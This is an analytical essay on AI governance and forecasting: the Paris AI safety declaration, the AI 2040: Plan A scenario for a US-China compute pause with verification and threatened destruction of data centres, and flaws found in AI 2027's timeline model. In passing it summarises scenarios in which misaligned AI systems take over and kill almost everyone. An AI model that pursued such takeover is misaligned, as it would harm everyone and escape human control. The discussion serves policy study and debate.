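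Suppose one of the companies finishes a powerful model next spring. Outside testing would take six weeks, and Google, which hasn't signed, will release a rival model in three. The company decides that testing isn't appropriate this time and releases its model. It could plausibly say it hasn't broken its promise, because the declaration doesn't specify who judges what is appropriate or how much risk makes testing necessary. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards and to independent evaluation, but they leave the standards to national authorities. In a country without such standards, these commitments add little.

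Now suppose that the model starts behaving dangerously. The declaration is more useful here, because developers promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, but they do not say what would trigger a shutdown. The signatories also commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but they recognise only the value of "exploring whether" creating a mechanism for cooperation would help.

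Macron's own summary was stronger than the declaration and left out "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a post in which he announced that everyone had made commitments on better independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models. Stanciuc also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

Defenders of loose wording can argue that it wins signatures and that governments can tighten the terms later. There is some evidence for the first claim. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine. Even so, the loose wording did not attract the US, China, Google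 or Meta.

Even small changes to such a text can matter. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian version leaves it out.

AI commitments have been tightened before. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2027 G20, whose members include both the US and China, may soon offer another opportunity. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards there.

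But companies can also loosen their terms. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The case for signing a loose text now is therefore stronger if the text includes a date for revising it, and the Paris declaration has no such date.

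### Limits of the method

Writing out one future can leave its author overconfident and fixated on it. To guard against this, the AI Futures Project recommends asking outside reviewers to find gaps, writing several scenarios with different starting points, and choosing policies that would also work in futures other than the author's favourite.

The group also admits that readers may get stuck on minor details. Like a novel, a scenario would read awkwardly if it said that the US nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so it doesn't show which events its writer is sure of or which ones the conclusion depends on. Footnotes and supplements can add this information, but they make a long document longer, and busy officials may only have time for a list of principles. The group still thinks a one-page scenario is better than none.

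The test also depends on who is writing. Someone may fail to write a success story for a good policy because they lack imagination or don't know how a ministry works, and a skilled writer may make a bad policy look plausible. The group's tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays a government, company or other actor, offer some protection, because a player who would benefit from breaking an agreement can break it.

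One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post rejected the idea that governments follow their incentives at all, citing Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls. The commenter was sure that American policy would change if Xi insulted Trump on television over AI, even though the two countries' interests would hardly change.

A co-author of the post replied that the group does not claim the world is in equilibrium, and that the question is a sanity check. A plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, but the plan's author can still argue that the actor probably will. This answers most of the objection, but authors still have to predict how a particular leader will behave, which is hard. If they can't, they can write one version with a president who follows the country's interests and another with a president who reacts to the insult, and see whether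 the policy works in both.

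## What did spelling out AI 2040: Plan A settle, and what did it leave open?

Plan A is roughly the two-sentence pause plan after a year of work on its details. The AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026 as a 90-page story with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as inspection and hidden AI projects. Thomas Larsen led the work with five co-authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director. The plan's subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

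### How the deal works

The turning point in Plan A comes in 2029, after a US presidential election dominated by AI. The president proposes that the US and China stop racing towards superintelligence, and Beijing agrees. In the first year, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare their big purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia AI chip. Companies stop training new models but may keep running old ones, and each country fits devices in the other's data centres to confirm this.

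The two governments also take joint control of the supply of new chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan and explains it on Astral Codex Ten, considers this easy because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they do.

Finding the existing chips is slightly harder. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. Alexander says the governments could locate 98.5% of them. In the plan, each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The hidden part could still be large. In the plan, 0.001% of the world's AI computing power is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, so the total is about 280 million. The missing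 1.5% would then be 4.2 million, or 420 times the amount at which companies first have to declare.

The governments move the chips they have found to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can check that monitoring equipment is working. The first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

In Plan A, training resumes in 2030, and companies have to publish "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*. This lets outsiders spot dangerous experiments and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the others allow. Together, the governments hold back new algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more chips, because they can shut down a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

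Finally, each side can destroy the other's computing power. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of the rival's forces. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep running. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the rival's data centres. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine, and hope it means neither side will gain by cheating.

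### What the authors changed as they wrote

While writing Plan A, the AI Futures Project realised that its pause depended on verification technology that did not yet exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. It called the programme "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that rushed COVID-19 vaccines into production. The discovery also changed what the group wants governments to do now, and its September summary for policymakers includes verification research among the immediate steps.

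The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* can start before the best monitoring equipment is ready. It begins with declarations, sales records and human inspectors, and training stays paused while engineers develop better tools. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is less confident and points to the Plan A team's own assessment, which lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Writing out the scenario showed that this equipment was missing and put its development in the timeline, but someone still has to invent it.

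The details also gave the deal a rough time limit. Alexander argues that it should achieve its aims within a decade or two, because a longer delay would be dangerous. The authors calculate that a government that hid 1.5% of the chips could use them to gain a decisive advantage after a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university might eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on its own computers. And treaties break down. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, by Alexander's count.

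Friedman reports that the authors put the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years in good condition (0.52²). The risk of collapse is the main reason the authors prefer Plan A to Plan S, an indefinite shutdown of frontier AI development. They are sympathetic to a shutdown, but they expect it to collapse eventually and the race to restart with less safety research done.

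### What the plan stipulates and what it predicts

Alexander says that the scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while America's rivals have to behave believably. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Critics who say that China would refuse are therefore disputing a forecast, but the authors never predicted that an American president would follow their recommendations.

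| Event in the plan | Stipulated or predicted? | What the authors offer in support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US proposes the deal and keeps making good decisions | Stipulated | This is what they recommend |
| China accepts | Predicted | China is losing the race and has similar fears |
| Inspectors find nearly all the chips | Predicted | Sales records, satellite images, few factories |
| American politics supports ambitious reforms in the 2030s | A mixture | Trustworthy AI forecasters advise voters and politicians |
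| The participating governments make wise joint decisions | Unclear | Public evidence, then bargaining |
| The US economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | Predicted | Their own economic model |

The difference also matters for the headline odds. According to Hamamoto, five of the authors put the chance that Plan A happens at between 3% and 15%. A figure of 10% could mean a 50% chance that Washington makes the offer and a 20% chance that Beijing accepts it, or a 12.5% chance of an offer and an 80% chance of acceptance. The second case is much better news for an American official, who can influence whether the US makes an offer but not whether China would accept.

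Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained that scenarios blend description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that the detail can create a false sense of coherence. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes the first point. The team published a supplement listing its assumptions and wishes it had done better, but considers some blurring an inherent difficulty of the format. On the second point, the response argues that coherence is hard to achieve. While writing, the team often found that an idea that had seemed good contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between them.

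### The phone call to Xi

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn found a large gap in the coherent story of *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing power and how they could destroy it, but hardly describes how they would settle a disagreement about what to allow.

The plan does include such a disagreement. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. This could be extremely valuable, but safety checks depend on studying an AI before its release, so they would mean little if it kept changing afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American regulators want a ban. The president calls Xi Jinping and, in the plan's words, "they bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi finally agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too.

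If Xi had refused, the president could have given in, kept arguing, or destroyed China's data centres and lost America's. 1a3orn argues that countries sign agreements to avoid such choices, and cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is supposed to produce different results from a pure contest of power. Plan A's lack of a tie-breaking rule may not be an accident, because any rule that suits Washington will tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would happily give other countries the deciding vote.

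One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, thought its choice was the best one, and welcomed better proposals. The author added that even if nations had to work things out case by case, public research and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement on the present.

1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing. The danger they face from AI today is diffuse and uncertain, but under the deal they would face a definite one, because a rival could cripple their economy at any time for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do this if its own economy depended less on AI chips, and China might also worry that an unstable American president would do it on impulse. Radar can detect a nuclear attack, but the warning of a dangerous AI project would come from experts, who often disagree.

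The rejoinder is convincing. The author's reply compares a world with the deal to a world without it, but governments will ask about disputes before they sign. AI 2040: Plan A describes what happens next, as its own method requires, but it describes a phone call that ends well and gives no procedure. The scene is vivid enough that a reader could easily miss this gap, which might have been more obvious if the text had said only "governments resolve disputes".

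1a3orn also objects to the privacy rules. Monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to what people ask AI systems and the answers they get. The plan guarantees that some consumer use goes unrecorded, but it caps this use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It allows 100 million under a weaker guarantee and 100 billion with no guarantee. The plan specifies elaborate penalties for a government that leaves the deal, but hardly any for one that quietly drops the privacy rules.

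The author who replied said that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. That room for private use makes the privacy rules easy to strengthen. But if the deal doesn't depend on those rules, a government can also drop them without endangering the deal.

### Would anyone punish a violation in time?

The threat to destroy data centres deters cheating only if a government can carry it out quickly. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calculates that there might be little time to do so, because computing power in the plan grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A country that broke the deal could use its share of that computing power to start an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster.

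The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compared with one at the start of the deal, it would therefore be

5² = 25 times faster in 2033, with 10² times the computing power

5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040, with 10⁴ times the computing power.

An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

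Inspectors would have to notice the cheating within that time, even if the cheating side had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The other side would then have to destroy the data centres at once, perhaps while the cheating side was flying in troops to defend them. A third AI power would complicate this. If Europe kept some data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the US could not destroy them all without China's help.

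Davidson worries most about whether a government would choose to act. Russia and the US don't attack each other with nuclear weapons because each expects the other to strike back. By the same reasoning, China wouldn't destroy American data centres, because it would lose its own. It gains from carrying out the threat only if

reduction in the risk of catastrophe × cost of a catastrophe > cost of carrying out the threat.

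Carrying out the threat would require more destruction as the plan succeeds. By the late 2030s, destroying the data centres would not be enough, because factories and robots could soon replace them. The two countries would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and with them most of their physical economies. The benefit depends on what their leaders believe at the time, and a president who doubts that AI is dangerous would see almost none. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country keeps some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, and after mutual destruction China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

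How much the dry tinder matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster hardly changes the risk. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent the explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to remove.

Davidson raised the problem when commenting on a draft, and AI 2040: Plan A answers it with mutual destruction. He leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. The resulting AI systems might be harder to understand, and new software could leak to hidden projects. But governments could later allow more chips if the freeze went badly, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. Under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one commenter ranks a version that limits chips among about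 five plans that can compete with the published one.

These objections show the value of writing the plan out. Nobody could have calculated the 14 hours from "the leading powers agree to pause".

### Being able to monitor a deal and wanting one

More broadly, Friedman argues that Plan A works out what inspectors could monitor and wrongly treats it as what governments would accept. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. The US and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should stay ahead.

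In Plan A, the US has about 80% of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China has 8%, according to Forethought. By 2040 their shares are 35% and 20%, and Chinese companies have also gained access to American research. These terms should appeal to Beijing, but may be unacceptable to Washington for the same reason. Some critics quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz also say that China wouldn't sign a deal that kept it in second place. If both objections are right, no division of computing power would satisfy both governments, even if the American president were wise.

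1a3orn doubts that China will feel desperate enough to sign the deal. The US leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. The plan's author conceded that a Chinese recovery would weaken the argument that China would accept, but replied that it would give the US more reason to want a deal. This is true, but both countries have to want the deal at the same time.

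Friedman also thinks the plan gives each government the other's strengths. In it, the American president reorganises private laboratories and data centres at a speed more typical of China, despite Congress, the courts and the Senate's role in approving treaties. The Chinese government accepts independent audits and publishes research it would normally keep secret. Canada and Mongolia agree to host targets for foreign missiles. Friedman would start with narrower measures, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and treat something like Plan A as a possible distant endpoint.

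Semafor similarly complains that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Where the complaint concerns American leaders, the authors can answer that they are recommending good behaviour, not predicting it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

There is a reasonable case for doing so. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals if governments attempt Plan A, and a 25% chance if they keep racing. By his estimates, campaigners who shifted one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A would reduce the chance of a takeover by 0.47 percentage points. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and the calculation excludes the possibility that campaigners help bring about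 a worse version of the plan.

But Friedman's objection applies in full to the predictions about China and about how long the treaty would last. Neither the recommendation nor better inspection equipment would answer it.

### Readers who reject the premise

Details about inspection won't persuade someone who thinks there is nothing worth inspecting. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found the plan so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't, and says each side is baffled that anyone holds the other view.

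Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks both camps are reasoning well from their own premises. He would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but he isn't confident of either. He suggests that the two camps agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored earlier red lines.

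Writing out the plan helped show which premises it needs. The forecast of 50% growth in one year drew some of the harshest criticism. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, for example, doubted that there was a realistic scenario for it. But Mowshowitz argues that the main recommendations would hold even if growth were slower, which seems right, because governments could still count chips and audit data centres. So the plan doesn't depend on the growth forecast, though it does depend on superintelligence arriving within a decade or two. Another reviewer, Andy Masley, had no firm view on the premises but was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in what followed from them.

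Larsen suspected that most of Krier's objections came from not believing in superintelligence. One commenter replied that they did believe in it, and that this belief was central to some of their doubts about the plan. Krier also argues that governments should keep their options open and learn by trial and error, and that a step-by-step plan for the whole economy fixes too much in advance.

The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A would give the world about ten more years for trial and error, with the evidence open to everyone. It compared the plan to those for the Normandy landings. Events soon diverged from those plans, but the effort would have been hopeless without them. This is a good defence of having a plan, but it doesn't fully meet Krier's objection. As the commenter who believes in superintelligence pointed out, forcing AI companies to publish their research is a very big change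 at the start, and someone could reasonably think it fixes too much in advance. The group had accused Krier of misrepresenting the plan, but Hamamoto reports that it later softened its reply and withdrew two of its claims.

### Revisions since August

In the interview with Lawfare, recorded on 3 August, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it may be easier to achieve and would make a deal with China more likely.

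Two days later the group published tentative proposals for the US alone. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and that cutting that share to about 10% would significantly slow the race.

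Like the verification programme, domestic regulation is an earlier step that could make the deal easier to reach. It also brings the group a little closer to Friedman, who wants domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. But this time the authors corrected the order only after publication, although they had plenty of chances to notice the problem during a year of writing.

When Hamamoto checked the plan's change log on 29 October, the latest entry was from 23 September. None of the changes on Hamamoto's list gives the United States and China a way to settle a dispute like the one over continual learning.

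## Can a detailed, quantified forecast such as AI 2027 still hide weak assumptions?

Nobody can check most of Plan A's predictions until governments sign something like it. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, is easier to test. It gives dates and numbers for events from mid-2025 onwards, and the group published the code behind its forecast of when AI would overtake human programmers. Within three months, a physicist had found serious problems in that code.

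### The story came before the model

Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the story and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

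In the story, AI takes over coding in early 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In one ending it kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and happens to solve the safety problem in time. Lifland says the group tried to write a hopeful ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem so quickly, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable, so the published ending relies on luck.

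AI 2027 comes with five research supplements, which a reader could easily mistake for the basis of the whole story. The story did roughly come out of the supplements on computing power and the AI's goals. But the group finished the ones on timelines (when AI reaches some level) and takeoff (how fast it improves afterwards) late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. According to Lifland, these two mainly explained the group's reasoning. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication.

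### How the model reached 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in AI *time horizons* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

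The forecasters then had to decide three things:

- **How long is a doubling?** They chose 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and its recent figure of 3.5.
- **How long a horizon does a superhuman coder need?** Lifland chose 10 years of work and Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.
- **Does growth speed up?** Both gave a 40–50% chance that every doubling takes the same time and a 40–45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave 10% to a slowdown.

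They also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and ran many simulations, drawing most inputs at random from ranges. Although their required horizons differed by a factor of 80, both got a median of 2027 from this method. Their overall forecasts, which also reflected a second model and their own judgement, were later: 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Three professional forecasters gave a combined median of 2033. All these numbers were public, but they appeared in a supplement to a story titled "AI 2027".

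### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

The physicist, who writes under the name titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, noticed why the required horizon made so little difference. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, then the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

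The total time for n doublings can never exceed 45 months, however large n is. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon within that period, on a date that doesn't depend on the time horizon it starts from. The table shows the calculation for three cases, ignoring any help from AI in doing the research.

| From → to | Doublings | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
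| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes → 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes → 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 *nanoseconds* → 10 years | 52 | 234 | 45 |

An AI that could only manage tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second would be useless. Starting the forecast there would delay the superhuman coder by more than 13 years with ordinary exponential growth, but by eight months on the accelerating curve. When a Reddit user ran the published code from this starting point, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The median moved to 2035 because the simulations also included the slower curves.

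The 10% figure matters far more. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15% it would do so after 30. Yet the original model fixed the figure at 10% in every simulation, with little explanation.

titotal's other main test was to run the model backwards. A good model of AI progress should roughly reproduce the past, but this one implied that in 2022 AI research was going at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI tools. That makes no sense, since the tools of 2022 were not slowing research down by 40%. The accelerating curve also fitted METR's older measurements badly.

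Even a good fit wouldn't have settled much, because METR had only 11 data points. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, if one accepts plausible excuses for ignoring some of the points:

| How the trend continues | When it reaches Lifland's 10-year horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | End of 2026 |
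| The fast doubling of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling time continues | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. The first date has passed without a superhuman coder, but the measurements available in 2025 could not have ruled it out.

The forecast's presentation also had problems. The second method was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the forecasters typed their own dates into the simulation instead. A graph on the *AI 2027* website, which Kokotajlo and Alexander later shared as new results came in, did not come from the model.

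### What the forecasters conceded and what they defended

The forecasters paid titotal $500 and gave a full answer in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They traced the strange result for 2022 to a bug. The model assumed that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, and it had to fill in the values between. Halfway there, the code gave

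√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06,

when Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

Fixing this delayed the median by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median under this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. As the forecasters point out, 30% is still substantial, and it would be enough to justify preparing. But the 27-month correction is longer than the 23 months between the story's publication and the arrival of its superhuman coder.

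They also apologised for the graph, which had its own bug. The correct curve would have been lower in 2025, and they argue that this would have made new results look like even stronger support for short timelines. On RE-Bench, they replied that the supplement had listed their own dates, and titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood.

The forecasters did not concede the nanosecond example. They argue that if progress gets easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. By that logic, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. This is a good answer to the example, but it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time can't be set separately, although the code allowed this.

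The main disagreement is about whether growth in AI's time horizon accelerates. The forecasters give two reasons to think it does. First, an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually go vertical. Second, long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a 1,000-year task needs to learn little more to handle a 2,000-year one. titotal doubts the second argument because short tasks have many more tutorials and worked examples than long ones, and current AI systems learn from examples.

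The forecasters seem to have the better case that the curve bends upwards at some point, but neither argument says when. Lifland later estimated how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied, and concluded that the curve was too steep at short horizons. He kept it because he found nothing better that was as simple. In the interview he gives a 90% chance to acceleration and calls the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations. (The other is that people "disagree wildly" about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.)

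titotal concludes that nobody should base life decisions on a model like this. Lifland answers that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on how long lawyers will be needed, and he thinks a flawed model is a better guide than intuition alone. Others took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's technical work but finds the broader conclusions overconfident, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

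Lifland's argument holds if readers know how much of the model is based on intuition. The forecasters didn't state this prominently in the supplement until December 2025, when they added a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Objections to the story itself

Gary Marcus objected in 2025 that *AI 2027* offered vividness in place of evidence that its events were probable. The experiments on the conjunction fallacy give him some support, and so does Lifland, who says that many of the story's details were individually unlikely. For instance, the group chose the goal it thought the AI was most likely to have, and Lifland recalls giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

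Mowshowitz's point about Plan A, that a story without surprises would be even less likely, also applies to *AI 2027*. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each month would never include one, but the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises. Marcus's objection therefore matters mainly for details that the conclusion depends on.

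Vitalik Buterin objected in 2025 that the attacker in AI 2027 benefits from explosive technological progress while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now. In the darker ending, AI systems kill people with biological weapons in 2030, after years of this progress. The same progress should also bring air filters that remove viruses, sensors that spot a new disease at once and much faster vaccines.

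Lifland thinks the weapon hardly matters, because by then people defer to the AI systems for everything and no longer have much power. This answers Buterin's objection for the countries that have handed over their defences, but the scenario still doesn't explain why nobody kept separate ones. As with Plan A's phone call to Xi, the precise detail makes the gap easy to overlook.

### The most likely year and the median

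Part of the public argument about *AI 2027* came from confusing a forecast's most likely year (the *mode*) with its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in some other year. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The median of an AI forecast usually falls after the mode because AGI could arrive decades later than the most likely year, but not decades earlier.

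In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complain that *The Guardian* and others compared the group's old mode with its new median, which exaggerated the change. Some also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The three admit that they hadn't reported their old medians prominently. Their actual medians for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, were:

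| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

At the start, the story's two main writers disagreed by 11 years. Readers of the story saw only one date.

### How the predictions have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

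| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was, in October |
| Other companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | The gap between the top US companies was more like 0–2 months |

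They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents. They also admitted that some of these predictions were easy because they were already true when *AI 2027* came out.

The headline figure depends on how the results are combined. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The forecasters had published a precise curve for coding time horizons, but it still took an argument to establish which curve counted as their prediction, and the grade depends on the answer. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace of the faulty graph.

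If real progress is running at 0.65 times the pace in AI 2027, the scenario's later dates can be stretched to match. AI 2027 put full automation of coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves that date to late 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence to mid-2029. This assumes that the real world is following the same path more slowly, which isn't true of everything. For example, the scenario has China centralising its AI research in mid-2026, and if China never does so, a later date won't make that prediction correct.

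The forecasters' timelines lengthened and then shortened. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, replaced their old model with one that put full coding automation about three to five years later. Where the difference is five years, they attribute two years to AI giving less help with research before it can fully automate coding. They attribute one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, to the computing power needed for experiments, and to updated estimates of other inputs.

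These repairs mattered more than new evidence. The old model assumed that improvements in AI software never get harder to find, and the forecasters write that they "didn't realize this implicit assumption". titotal's critique, based on a long, hostile reading of the code, doesn't mention it either. The forecasters found it after publication, when they built a replacement model.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the next update, came out in August. It shortened the timelines slightly and put progress at 70–90% of *AI 2027*'s pace. It was still the latest update in late November, judging by the AI Futures Project's list of posts.

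That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. The forecasts also now assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a government slowdown would not count against them.

The August update relies less on time horizons and more on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In its simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until AI can replace the programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a finishing line of 20. That gives

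5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

or spring 2028. Anyone can see what happens if a guess is wrong. If today's uplift is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the answer is autumn 2027. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, it is spring 2030.

Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date. Lifland and colleagues say that they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

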